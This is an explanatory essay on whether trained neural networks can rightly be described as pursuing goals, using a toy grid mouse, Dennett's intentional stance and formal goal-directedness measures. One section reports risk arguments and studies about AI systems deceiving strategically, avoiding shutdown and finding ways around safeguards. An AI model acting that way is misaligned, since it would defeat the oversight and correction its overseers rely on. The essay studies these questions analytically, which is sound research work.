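# When describing a trained network as an optimizer explains its behavior and when it misleads

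## Three ways to describe the same network

A neural network is a computer program whose behavior depends on a large set of numbers that no programmer chose. Its input, which might be an image, a sentence or the state of a game, passes through layers of simple connected units and comes out as a label, a word or a move. The numbers, called weights, are the strengths of the connections between units. A training algorithm sets them by repeatedly running the network on examples, scoring the results and adjusting the weights slightly to improve the score. The largest models train on billions or trillions of examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In reinforcement learning, which is commonly used to train systems that act, the score is a reward for what the network does.

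Training of this kind produces a policy, a mapping from what a system observes to what it does. It selects the policy using an objective, a function that scores outcomes (also called a utility function or reward function). Knowing the objective therefore helps a lot in predicting the system's behavior. But the objective is part of the training algorithm. No step in training copies it into the network, and a network can score perfectly without containing anything like it.

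This leaves two ways of describing the finished network. A mechanistic account predicts behavior from the network's internal states and the rules by which they change. An optimization description instead names an objective and assumes that the network's actions tend to score well on it. For large models, a full mechanistic account is mostly unavailable, since researchers often cannot trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Saying what a model is "trying" to do takes only half a sentence, so people do it constantly, but it is hard to know when they can rely on such a description.

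### A mouse, a grid and a piece of cheese

A simple example is a network that moves a mouse around a five-by-five grid with a piece of cheese on one square. At each step, the network receives the layout of the grid and moves the mouse up, down, left or right. Throughout training, the cheese is in one of the four corners and the mouse can be on any of the other 24 squares, which gives 4 × 24 = 96 positions that need a move. The objective awards one point for reaching the cheese and subtracts a tenth of a point for each move, so the shortest routes score best.

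Suppose three training runs end in three different networks, all with perfect scores.

Table is a lookup table, a list that stores one of four moves for each of the 96 positions. Each move takes two bits to specify, so the whole list takes 192 bits.

Rule, which has no list, works out the horizontal and vertical distances to the cheese and makes the move that reduces the larger one, going horizontally if they are equal. This is a heuristic, meaning a rule that maps situations to actions without comparing the outcomes of alternatives.

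The Search network does compare outcomes. In general, search means generating several candidate actions or plans, scoring them and choosing by the score. This network simulates every sequence of one move, then every sequence of two, and so on until at least one sequence ends on the cheese. If several do, it chooses one whose first move reduces the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances to the cheese, or the horizontal distance if the two are equal. On an open grid such a sequence always exists, because a shortest route can take its horizontal and vertical moves in any order. The network makes the first move of the chosen sequence and then searches again. When the mouse is in the corner opposite the cheese, the shortest route takes eight moves, and 70 of the 4⁸ = 65,536 sequences of that length reach the cheese.

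With that tie-break, Search makes the same moves as Rule. If Table stores the same 96 moves, all three networks behave identically in training, and someone watching the mouse there could not tell which network was controlling it.

Table, Rule and Search no longer all behave the same way under distribution shift, when a network meets situations that differ from those in its training. If the cheese is on the center square, for example, Table has no entry for the position, so its move depends on some detail that training never affected, such as a default move. If the cheese can be on any square, there are 25 × 24 = 600 positions, and Table has entries for 96 of them and none for the other 504. Rule and Search work as before because neither computation refers to corners.

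Now suppose the cheese is back in the top right corner, the mouse starts in the top left, and there is a wall on the middle square of the top row. Rule moves the mouse one square right and then pushes it against the wall indefinitely, because the distances stay the same and so does the output. Table gets stuck at the same spot because its entries record only where the mouse and the cheese are. Search finds no sequence of four or five moves that reaches the cheese, so it takes a route of six (right, down, three more to the right, up). A version of Search with no walls in its simulated grid would plan a route through the wall and get stuck in the same place as Rule.

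"It wants the cheese" is an optimization description of the mouse, but in ordinary speech it is imprecise. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, ask of a similar mouse how strong the want must be and whether wanting cheese tomorrow would count. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. (Goal-directedness is how well we can predict a system's behavior by assuming it pursues an objective.) On the grid, we settle such questions by stipulating a scoring rule, one point minus a tenth per move. Under that rule, "It wants the cheese" fits Table, Rule and Search equally well in training. With the cheese in the center it fails for Table, and with the wall in place it fails for Rule as well. Search is the only one whose behavior it predicts in all three settings.

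Real networks are messier than the grid example. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, expect learned programs to often behave like collections of partial programs and heuristics. But their general point also applies to the grid example. Two networks can do equally well on the training set while computing their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently elsewhere. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, retrained production-grade systems for tasks such as medical imaging and language processing, changing only arbitrary choices like the random seed. The resulting models did equally well on new examples of the kind used in training, but performed differently on tests built to probe other conditions.

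### Three uses of "It wants the cheese"

Whether an optimization description is worth having alongside a mechanistic account depends on its purpose. People may use it to briefly summarize behavior they have already seen, to predict behavior under new conditions, or to make a claim about what is inside the network. Success at one of these is weak evidence of success at another.

Summary is the least demanding use. On the grid, "It wants the cheese" determines the move in 32 of the 96 positions, the ones where mouse and cheese share a row or a column. In each of the other 64, two moves are equally good, so one more bit is needed to recover the actual choice. With the description, specifying every move therefore takes 64 bits, compared with 192 for the full list. The one-line recipe inside Rule, which is a mechanistic account, does better because it fixes all 96 moves. Brevity alone is no reason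 to talk about goals if an equally brief account of the mechanism is available.

For real networks it usually isn't available, and a goal summary can then be very compact. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a given color and shape, some on one target and some on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The 24 objects form 276 pairs, and Brown and Young replaced each agent's 276 results with 24 scores, one per object. The gap between two scores gives the probability of choosing one object over the other.

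They also tested whether the scores could predict choices as well as summarize them. When fitted on three quarters of the pairs, the scores identified the more frequently chosen object in about 90% of the remaining pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. This consistency is surprising because training had rewarded one object at a time and had not constrained choices between unfamiliar objects. The test was modest, though, because the held-out mazes differed from the fitted ones only in which two objects they contained, which is closer to moving the cheese than to putting up a wall. The last training target alone would not have been enough to work out the scores, because the agents kept values from the first stage of training through the second.

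The main appeal of describing a network by its goals is predicting its behavior in new conditions, but the best-known failures of goal descriptions also occur there. On one influential view, this predictive use is also what justifies them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes this view, building on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires.

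The standard cautionary case, like the grid, involves a mouse and cheese. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a network to steer a mouse through mazes in which the cheese was always in the top right corner. When they moved the cheese, the mouse ignored it and went competently to the corner. "It wants the cheese" and "It wants the top right corner" had both fit the training behavior perfectly. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization and distinguish it from a capability failure, in which the system stops doing anything sensible. Table has a capability failure when the cheese is in the center.

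A few unusual training mazes may not be enough to rule out the wrong description. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) varied the share of training mazes with the cheese away from its usual corner. Under a standard training method, the mouse kept behaving as if the corner were the target until that share reached about 10%. In a variant where the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, 1% was enough. The share of contrary examples a network needs therefore depends on which cue it could be following, and good performance over many thousands of training mazes is weak evidence of its objective if hardly any of them distinguish the candidates.

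Sometimes neither candidate is right. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network from the same project, trained on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block at the top right. In some new mazes it went to the cheese and in others to the corner. Across about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and the corner forked, always predicting "cheese" was correct 71.4% of the time. A simple statistical model that also used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the fork, was correct 82.4% of the time. Describing the network as pursuing the cheese was therefore useful, but a description that let the goal vary with the maze's layout was better.

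Language models show a similar pattern. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave the model GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and had it move to a goal square. In one version, the grid also held a key that opened nothing. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, which fits the description "It wants to reach the goal square." It also picked up the useless key in 17% of them, which that description gives no reason to expect.

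The remaining use of "It wants the cheese", as a claim about the network's internals, requires a different kind of evidence. Here the sentence means that something in the network represents the cheese and that the network chooses moves based on where they lead. This is true of Search but not of Table. Rule is harder to classify because it computes where the cheese is relative to the mouse but never compares outcomes. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) coined the term mesa-optimizer for a trained network that itself runs an optimization algorithm, and only Search would qualify among these three.

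Behavior is a poor guide to whether a system has a particular goal. Arghal and colleagues point out that a system with the goal may fail because it lacks the ability, and a system with some other goal may behave well because doing so happens to be useful. One remedy is intervention, which means deliberately changing one part of a system to see what else changes. Mini and colleagues found eleven sets of internal values in their maze network that seemed to track the cheese, and overwrote them with values copied from other mazes. The network's preferred move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place. Setting one internal value out of 32,768 was often enough to send the mouse toward a spot with no cheese, although some parts of the maze remained hard to steer it to.

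That is good evidence that the network represents the position of the cheese and uses it, but not that the network searches. Changing Rule's record of where the cheese is would redirect that mouse too, even though Rule doesn't simulate moves.

### Why the answer matters for risk

Much of the concern about losing control of AI systems depends on describing them as optimizers. The usual argument is that a system pursuing almost any objective has reason to acquire resources, avoid shutdown and get around interference, because these help it achieve that objective. If the description fits a system only in the way it fits Rule, a new safeguard may stop the behavior, as the wall did. If it fits in the way it fits Search, the system may find a way around the safeguard, so testers who have seen one barrier stop it should be slow to assume that the next one will.

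Existing experiments have not settled which description fits current models. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies and rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible". The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of loss of control. Of the eight properties they examined, strategic deception had the broadest support, but they could not tell whether the models were deceiving in pursuit of a goal or matching patterns in artificial prompts. A model that only matches patterns might well behave differently when the prompts look less like a test, whereas one that deceives in pursuit of a goal would probably keep doing so wherever deception helps, including in situations no evaluator thought to try. The systems in those studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, and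 newer models are more capable.

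## The view that a goal description is justified by what it predicts

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, argues that a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts a wide range of its behavior. Nothing further has to be true of the system, so a goal description can be correct even if no one could open the system up and find the goal there. Dennett was writing about people, animals and simple machines, but the criterion also applies to trained networks. "It wants the cheese" is then justified to the extent that it predicts what the mouse does.

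### Stones, thermostats and chess computers

Dennett compares three strategies for prediction, which he calls stances, and he later summarized the theory in *Intentional Systems Theory* (2007). In the physical stance, we predict what a thing will do from what it is made of and the laws of physics, as when we predict that a dropped stone will fall. In principle this works for everything, but nobody can use it to predict what a laptop will do next.

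Someone taking the design stance skips the physics and assumes that a thing will do what it was designed to do. For example, someone who turns up a thermostat in a cold room can predict that the boiler will come on without knowing whether the thermostat uses a metal strip or a chip. This is quicker than working from the physics but riskier, because the prediction fails when the thing breaks. Dennett remarks that you have to go back to physics to predict what an alarm clock will do when it is pumped full of liquid helium.

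The intentional stance uses goals to predict behavior. You decide to treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and predict that it will do whatever best serves those wants. For example, a chess computer will not take your knight if that would lead to losing its rook, because it "knows" the rook would be lost and "wants" to keep it. Such reasoning seldom picks out a single move, but it narrows the options a great deal, because a typical position has many legal moves and perhaps only half a dozen worth considering.

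Describing a network as an optimizer is a version of the intentional stance, with an objective in place of desires. Mechanistic accounts fall under the other two stances. Multiplying out every weight in a network is close to the physical stance, while Rule's recipe (make the move that reduces the larger distance) belongs to the design stance.

Dennett applies the intentional stance even to a thermostat, which turns off the boiler because it believes the room is warm enough. He tests the limits of the stance with the lectern in a lecture hall. Suppose the lectern believes that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. A rational lectern would then stay put, and the lectern does. But everyone already knew it would, and chose the belief and the desire to match. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove in their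 own framework that every system has some goal-and-belief reading, if only a trivial one. So it is not enough for a goal description to fit; it has to give its user predictions they did not already have.

### Patterns that are worth some errors

Dennett insists that whether the strategy works on a given system is an objective fact. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) uses an idea from information theory to explain what sort of fact it is. Listing every dot in a picture made of ten rows of ninety dots, each black or white, takes 900 bits. If the picture shows five black bars separated by white ones, "ten black, ten white, and so on" reproduces it in far fewer bits. By Dennett's definition, data contain a real pattern if some description of them is shorter than the full list, whether or not anyone has thought of it.

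The description can be shorter than a dot-by-dot list even when the pattern is imperfect. If 1% of the dots are the wrong color, there are nine exceptions, and locating each one takes about 10 bits. That adds 90 bits to the rule for the bars, and the total is still much shorter than the list. If 25% are wrong, locating the 225 exceptions individually would take more bits than the list, but a more efficient code reduces the total to roughly 730 bits. At 50%, there is no pattern left, and the description is no longer shorter than the list.

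Those figures are for reproducing the picture exactly, which we often don't need to do. Dennett imagines two people, Jones and Brown, betting on what comes next in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and sets his odds to allow for frequent errors. Brown has found some order in what Jones treats as noise, so he is wrong only 5% of the time, but he has to work much harder for each prediction. Both get rich, and Jones may do better because he can place more bets. Dennett sees no reason to call either pattern the wrong one, and points out that engineers also accept some error in exchange for easier calculation when they use Newton's mechanics instead of Einstein's.

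Jones and Brown could both try to predict the mouse's path in the maze network that Mini and colleagues studied. Jones would predict that the mouse will head for the cheese at every fork. Brown would also measure a few distances, and would be right more often. Jones's method is probably good enough for a spectator, but probably not for someone who needs the mouse to stay out of a particular corner.

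A brief description alone is a weak reason to trust a pattern. McAllister (2026), in *Is Any Pattern Nonreal?*, points out that we can split any set of data into a pattern and a remainder in infinitely many ways. Measurements of sea level, for example, contain a bulge at the equator from the earth's rotation, broad hills and valleys from uneven gravity, and smaller variations from tides and currents. A researcher studying one of these treats the others as noise. McAllister argues that we can't distinguish real patterns from spurious ones by how economically they describe the data or how well they extend to new data, so if any pattern is real, all of them are.

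This is a serious problem for anyone who wants "real" to mark out a special class. It matters less for prediction, as long as we compare the two descriptions on cases that neither was fitted to. In the training mazes of Langosco and colleagues, no amount of compression could have distinguished "It wants the cheese" from "It wants the top right corner", but moving the cheese did.

Another question is what a goal description compresses. Dennett treats a simple high-level model as a compressed record of a system's fine-grained behavior, and *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022) argues that the way data scientists work complicates this reading. On the grid, "It wants the cheese" condenses the list of training moves, but nobody could recover a single weight from it, so it compresses the policy but not the network that implements it.

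### The objection from the source code

Suppose that training has finished and we have the network's final weights in a file. We can then run the network on any input and see exactly what it does. By the standard that disqualified the lectern, the goal description seems unjustified, because it offers no prediction that we could not already make. Its only use would be to save us the computation.

Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) give a strong version of this objection's premise in *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*. They argue that calling neural networks black boxes is inappropriate, because people designed and built them and so know their mechanistic structure, their purpose and the mathematical function they are supposed to approximate.

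The philosopher Robert Nozick raised an early form of the objection. In his example, Martians are so clever that we are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They predict the stock market by tracking particles, without thinking of anyone as wanting anything. The question is whether, from their point of view, we lack beliefs and desires. Dennett replies that the Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker orders 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict every movement of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But they don't see that countless other movements, even another person's, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market.

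He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and a human who both overhear Mrs. Gardner on the telephone, telling her husband to pick up some wine on the way home with his boss. The human predicts that a car will arrive within the hour carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only by computing everything that happens on the way, including the braking that avoids a collision at an intersection five miles away. To someone without the concepts of belief and desire, the human's success with so little information would look like magic.

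An example in *Real Patterns* is closer to the frozen network, because the observer has the complete source code. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells changes step by step. A cell with exactly three neighbors on will be on at the next step, a cell with exactly two stays as it is, and every other cell goes off. Anyone who knows the grid's current state can apply this rule to predict every later state perfectly. In principle, one could build a chess-playing computer out of patterns in this grid, using on the order of ten trillion cells. An observer who recognizes the chess player can predict its next move by thinking about chess, instead of updating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. The goal description is therefore still useful to an observer who has the source code.

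For trained networks, I think the reply has to be judged question by question.

This view fails when someone already has the input and wants to know the output. Running the network once gives the exact output, so if the goal description predicts a different one, the description is wrong. Dennett ranks physical-stance predictions above design-stance ones, and design-stance predictions above intentional-stance ones, but says the better predictions usually require an unbearable amount of computation. One pass through a frozen network, however, takes no more computation than using the network does.

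The reply is much stronger when part of the input is missing. Suppose you have all of Rule's weights and know that the cheese is in the top right corner of an open grid, but not where the mouse starts. You can't compute its next move, but you can still predict from "It wants the cheese" that it will reach the top right corner within eight moves. You could also make this prediction by running the network from all 24 starting squares, but then you would have found the pattern that the goal description states. For a language model that browses the web or answers email, most of the future input is missing, because it depends on what other people write and partly on what the model has done by then, which the weights don't contain.

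A goal description can also still apply when the network changes. If we retrain with a different random seed, the weights all change and calculations with the old ones are useless, but the new mouse may well go for the cheese too. In training, Table, Rule and Search produce the same behavior in different ways, much as there are different ways to order the same 500 shares. The description may not carry over to new conditions, where D'Amour and colleagues found that retrained copies of a system can behave differently from one another.

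The Martian argument compares the goal description with a weak alternative, since particle physics is such an awkward way to predict a stockbroker. A stronger alternative is a short recipe that someone has extracted by studying the network's weights. The recipe is about as brief as the goal description and more precise, and it applies to any network that implements it. The Martian argument gives no reason to prefer the goal description to such a recipe.

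We usually don't have such a recipe for a real network, so the goal description is still useful. Knowing what function the network is supposed to approximate doesn't give us the recipe, because Table, Rule and Search were all supposed to approximate the same function.

In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposes that a goal description is justified when it unites behaviors that no single mechanism unites. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different sensory inputs, and it isn't credible that physiologists would find anything these behaviors share that sets them apart from the rest of what the animal does. The description "it is looking for food" does unite them. A thermostat has one simple mechanism behind everything it does, so describing it as having a goal adds no unity. The same is true of Rule. For a large network,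 we may not know which case we are in until someone has looked for the mechanism.

### The billiard player who doesn't solve equations

Economists have a similar argument. In 1953 Milton Friedman wrote that an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew complicated mathematical formulas. Friedman did not believe that players do the mathematics. He was confident in the description because he thought a player who couldn't reach essentially the same result wouldn't be an expert. He used the same argument to defend the assumption that firms maximize profits.

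A critic writing in Evonomics objects that the analogy gives us no information about billiard players and that the argument is circular. The objection has some merit. If "expert" just means someone who makes the shots, then experts make them by definition. Likewise, if we pick a network because it scored perfectly in training, we learn nothing by predicting that it will score well on the same examples.

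The as-if description has real content when it covers new shots, but that is also where the missing mechanism starts to matter. On a table with a slower cloth, a player who really solved equations would need only one new number for the friction, while a player who goes by feel would need some practice. "As if he knew the formulas" fits both players on the old table, so we can't use it to tell which one we have. Friedman's answer is that a hypothesis has to include the circumstances in which it works. The formula for objects falling in a vacuum works well for a ball dropped from a roof but very badly for a feather. That is reasonable, but it means learning by trial where a hypothesis fails, and with a powerful AI system we would like to know beforehand.

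Dennett goes further than Friedman and holds that the pattern is real, not just a convenient fiction. Tyler Millhouse, who co-edited a book on the idea, makes a similar point in the University of Arizona's *Real Patterns in Science and Nature* (2026), where he says that information theory can help explain how we can learn about reality from imperfect and idealized models.

But a real pattern in the data we have may not continue beyond that data. Dennett says the intentional stance works because engineers designed the thermostat well and evolution designed people to believe and want roughly what they ought to. He admits that this is true but doesn't explain how the machinery works. The equivalent explanation for a network is that training selected it for a high score. This gives us reason to expect the goal description to hold under conditions like those in training, and much less reason to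 expect it to hold elsewhere.

### The verdict on Table, Rule and Search

On Dennett's view, the goal description is equally justified for all three networks in the 96 training positions. They make the same moves, and the same goal description shortens the list of those moves, so the pattern is as real for Table as for Search, even though Table is only a list.

When the cheese can be anywhere, Table has no entry for 504 positions. Suppose its default move in those positions is "up". That move brings the mouse closer to the cheese in 210 of them, which is exactly the average for a mouse that moves at random. "It wants the cheese" therefore has no predictive value for Table outside training.

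For Rule, "It wants the cheese" doesn't predict that the mouse will get stuck at the wall. But the intentional stance allows for false beliefs, so we can try "It wants the cheese and never learns about walls." Such repairs can become far-fetched. Dennett makes fun of an interpreter who insists that a woman mistook the bullets in her gun for foil-wrapped chocolates and so didn't believe it was loaded. Here, though, a single added belief fits every arrangement of walls and correctly predicts new places where the mouse will get stuck. On Dennett's view that is a good goal description, though it has little practical use for anyone who has Rule's recipe.

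The goal description works best for Search. It holds when the cheese is in the center and when the wall is in place, and it saves a lot of work even for someone who has the program. When the shortest route takes eight moves, Search simulates 87,380 sequences before making its first move, while a person can see roughly where the mouse will go by looking at the grid.

Success over such a wide range is also some evidence about what is inside the network. If each of the 23 squares not occupied by the mouse or the cheese can be open or a wall, there are about five billion possible arrangements of mouse, cheese and walls, and a lookup table would need an entry for each. Dennett uses this kind of rapid growth in possibilities to argue that brains must have some compact way of representing the world, though he doesn't think the argument establishes what it is.

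Successfully predicting a system's behavior from a goal doesn't show whether the system searches. The version of Search that has no walls in its simulated grid makes the same moves as Rule in every layout. On Dennett's view, the two networks therefore have the same goal and the same blind spot, although Search compares thousands of routes and Rule compares two distances.

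## Measuring how much a goal description predicts

Dennett's criterion doesn't specify how well a goal description has to predict behavior, or which alternative it has to outperform. Researchers have since tried to settle both questions with formulas. Some compare goal descriptions with simple input-output rules and others compare them with random moves, and this choice often determines whether a goal description passes.

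### Agents against devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares how well two descriptions of the same system predict its behavior. Any system can be described in both ways. One description treats it as a device, meaning a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The other treats it as an agent, meaning something that acts to score well on some function.

Nobody knows in advance which rule or which goal to try, so each predictor is a mixture, a weighted average over many candidates. Candidates that predicted the moves so far gain weight and the others lose it. Let D be the probability that the device mixture gave to the whole observed sequence of moves, and A the probability that the agent mixture gave to it. If both descriptions start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

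P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

and the probability of "device" is the remainder.

In the experiments, a triangle moves up, down, left or right in a small grid with walls and four colored balloons, along paths that the experimenters chose. A device responds only to its last move and to what is in the cell ahead (a wall, nothing, or a balloon of one of the four colors). That makes 4 × 6 = 24 situations with four possible moves in each, so there are 4²⁴ possible rules, about 280 trillion. The device mixture learns from the path itself, starting with a probability of 1/4 for each move in a new situation. If the same move has followed all n times a situation has come up, the mixture gives that move a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 4), which is 70% after six repetitions.

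The agent mixture contains four goals, one for each balloon. An agent picks one of the best moves toward its balloon with probability 1 − ε and some other move with probability ε. Orseau and colleagues average over the possible values of ε, so a system that makes mistakes can still count as an agent.

The table gives their results as negative log likelihoods, −ln D and −ln A, so lower is better. Each unit, called a nat, is a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

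| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon by a detour | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
| Turns whenever a wall is ahead | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Changes balloons partway (agent's goal fixed) | 64.49 | 92.14 | Device |
| Changes balloons partway (agent's goal can change) | 64.49 | 30.30 | Agent |
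| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device |

The odds that the circling triangle is a device are nearly 300 million to one, because simple reactions explain circling without mentioning balloons. The straight run favors the agent description by about 940 to one. The detour took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough, but the odds still favored the agent description, because this balloon was so hard to reach that simple reactions would rarely have led there.

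People who see the triangle follow walls are tempted to say that it wants to avoid them. Orseau and colleagues think this temptation goes away once you notice that "turn right at a wall" covers everything the triangle does. They may be right, but avoiding walls was not one of the four goals in their agent mixture. The figure of 45.55 is the penalty for describing wall-following as an attempt to reach a balloon, so it doesn't show that every goal would predict the behavior worse than the rule does.

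The result also depends on the list of candidates when the triangle heads for one balloon, turns back before reaching it and goes to another. If an agent has to keep one goal for the whole path, the device description scores higher. When Orseau and colleagues let agents change goals with probability 1/(t + 1) at step t, the agent description scores 34 nats higher.

Changing the list of devices can have the opposite effect. Rule, the mouse controller that reduces the larger distance, would tend to look like an agent in this comparison because none of the listed devices takes a distance as input. Suppose we add Rule to the list. On an eight-move trip from the corner opposite the cheese, Rule predicts every move with certainty. The description "it wants the cheese" doesn't determine which of two equally short moves the mouse makes at seven of the steps, so its log loss is at least 7 ln 2 = 4.85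 nats. Even if Rule started with a weight of one in 4²⁴, it would overtake the goal description after seven such trips.

### With unlimited computing power

Orseau and colleagues also consider a list of devices that includes every rule a computer could follow. A Solomonoff prior gives each rule a starting weight of 2^−ℓ, where ℓ is the length in bits of a program for it, so rules with shorter programs start with more weight.

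One possible program is a general planner that takes any goal and works out the best moves. Suppose the planner is c bits long. An agent whose goal takes k bits to write down then also appears among the devices, as a program of about c + k bits. Its weight there is smaller than its weight among the agents by a factor of 2^c. The same is true of every agent, so

D ≥ 2^−c × A

and the agent description can never lead by more than c bits, however long anyone watches. With a planner of 10,000 bits, the lead over a million moves averages at most a hundredth of a bit per move. In the long run, an observer with unlimited computing power gains almost nothing from goals, which is roughly the position of Nozick's Martians.

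For everyone else, the advantage of a goal description has to come from saving computation. Orseau and colleagues therefore suggest a speed prior, which also penalizes programs for the time they take to run, so that adding a planner to the devices no longer carries only a small penalty. But the agent mixture is still not penalized for the time its planning takes, and almost everything may then look like an agent. As one possible correction, they reduce the weight of each goal from 2^−ℓ to 2^−2ℓ. They give no argument for this penalty, and a different one would move the line between agents and devices.

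How much a goal description predicts depends in practice on who uses it, because the user has to do the planning. The policy network in DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo can play at a high level without looking ahead. Orseau and colleagues use it as an example of a purely reactive system that is still natural to describe in terms of goals, since "it wants to win" is much shorter than a list of its weights. But to predict a move from this description, someone has to find strong Go moves. A professional can do that, while a beginner learns little from the description except that the network will probably win.

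### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues' measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), is how much better a goal predicts behavior than random guessing does. It leaves out the rival rules.

The first step is to choose an objective and work out what behavior to expect from a system that pursues it. Assuming perfect pursuit would be too strict, so they consider every level of success the system could have. For each level, they take the policy that achieves it while being as random as possible in every other respect. (Entropy is a measure of randomness, and maximizing it avoids assumptions that the objective doesn't justify.) The result is a soft-optimal policy, which gives action a in situation s the probability

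π_β(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all available actions. Q(s, a) is the score to expect after taking action a. In tasks with several moves, it allows for later moves that are themselves partly random. The number β sets how strongly the policy favors better actions. At β = 0 it acts at random, and as β grows it almost always takes a best action.

The second step is to find the β that best predicts what the system really does, and compare the result with random guessing:

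MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( ln π_β(a | s) − ln(1/n) ) ]

Here n is the number of available actions, the sum runs over the system's decisions, and E is the average over its actual behavior.

In their example, a mouse in the middle of a corridor sees cheese on the left or right and goes toward it 80% of the time. The objective gives +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. A soft-optimal mouse goes to the cheese with probability e^β / (e^β + e^−β), which equals 0.8 when β = ln 2. The average log probability of the real mouse's moves is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50. Predicting left or right with equal probability gives ln(1/2) = −0.69, and the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a single choice between two moves, so going the wrong way 20% of the time lowers the score by almost three quarters.

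Multiplying every value of the objective by ten doesn't change the score, because β shrinks by the same factor. A system scores zero for any objective it can't affect. The maximum score rises with the number of decisions, so scores from tasks of different lengths are hard to compare.

MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if a system's actions can affect next week's state only through tomorrow's, the system is at least as goal-directed toward tomorrow's state as toward next week's. This means that testers don't have to wait for distant outcomes, but also that a high score for some outcome doesn't show whether the outcome is an end or just a step toward one.

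If nobody knows what the objective might be, the same method can be used to search a family of objectives and report the highest score found. The search may miss the best candidate, so this score is only a lower bound on the highest score in the family.

### Scores at the edge of a cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tried the measure in CliffWorld, a grid of four rows and ten columns. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but a cliff runs along the top row. Wind pushes the agent one extra square up with probability 0.3. The goal square is worth +10, each cliff square −10 and every other square −1.

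One experiment replaced a share of an optimal policy's moves with random ones. With 10% random moves, the policy scored 2.4 nats for the objective it was built to pursue. The score fell to 0.20 with 50% random moves and to almost nothing with 70% or more. The score falls as randomness increases, as one would hope, but 2.4 is surprisingly low. In the other experiment, the fully optimal policy for the same one-square goal scored 37.8, so 10% random moves seem to have removed over 90% of the score.

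The fitting procedure probably explains much of this. It chooses β so that the soft-optimal policy earns the same average score as the real one. Random moves near a cliff lower that average sharply, so β comes out low, and the model then predicts careless moves everywhere, even though the real policy takes the best move at least nine times out of ten. When MacDermott and colleagues used a small neural network to search for a better-fitting objective, the same policy scored 26.1. A low score for a particular objective can therefore come from the wrong model of a system's mistakes, even when the objective is right.

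The other experiment made the task easier by extending the goal region from one square to two, three and four squares along the edges. The optimal policies scored 37.8, 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 when measured against their own objectives. The scores fell overall because doing well is weaker evidence that a policy has a goal when many policies would do well. When the objective came from the neural network instead, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. They could exceed the scores for the true objective because the policies headed for the nearest goal squares, and an objective that rewarded only those squares predicted their moves better. So the objective that best predicts a policy can differ from the one that produced it, even when the policy is optimal.

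### Where a high or low score misleads

The score depends heavily on which outcomes the objective may refer to. If it may refer to the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum, because "it wants to do exactly what it does" predicts perfectly. Dennett's lectern raises the same problem. MacDermott and colleagues therefore see little point in measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward its own text. Leaving out the variable that the system is steering makes the score misleadingly low. In their view, a low score shows a lack of evidence for a goal but doesn't rule one out.

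The situations used for the measurement matter just as much. If each of the 96 training positions on the cheese grid is a separate decision, and a move gets one point for bringing the mouse closer to the cheese, then Table, Rule and Search all score 0.92 nats per move out of a possible 1.39. On the 504 positions where the cheese is not in a corner, Rule and Search still score 0.92, but Table, whose default move "up" is no better than chance there, scores exactly zero. Nobody could have predicted that drop from the first score. MacDermott and colleagues think that measuring under deliberate changes to the environment, as in causal tests of adaptation, might separate lasting goals from accidental ones, but they leave this to later work.

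A mouse that avoids the cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19, with β = −ln 2. This partly makes sense, because failing that consistently is no more likely to be an accident than succeeding that consistently. But anyone testing a system for safety would want to know whether it is pursuing an outcome or preventing it. MacDermott and colleagues point out that making the score negative for policies that do worse than random would fix the problem.

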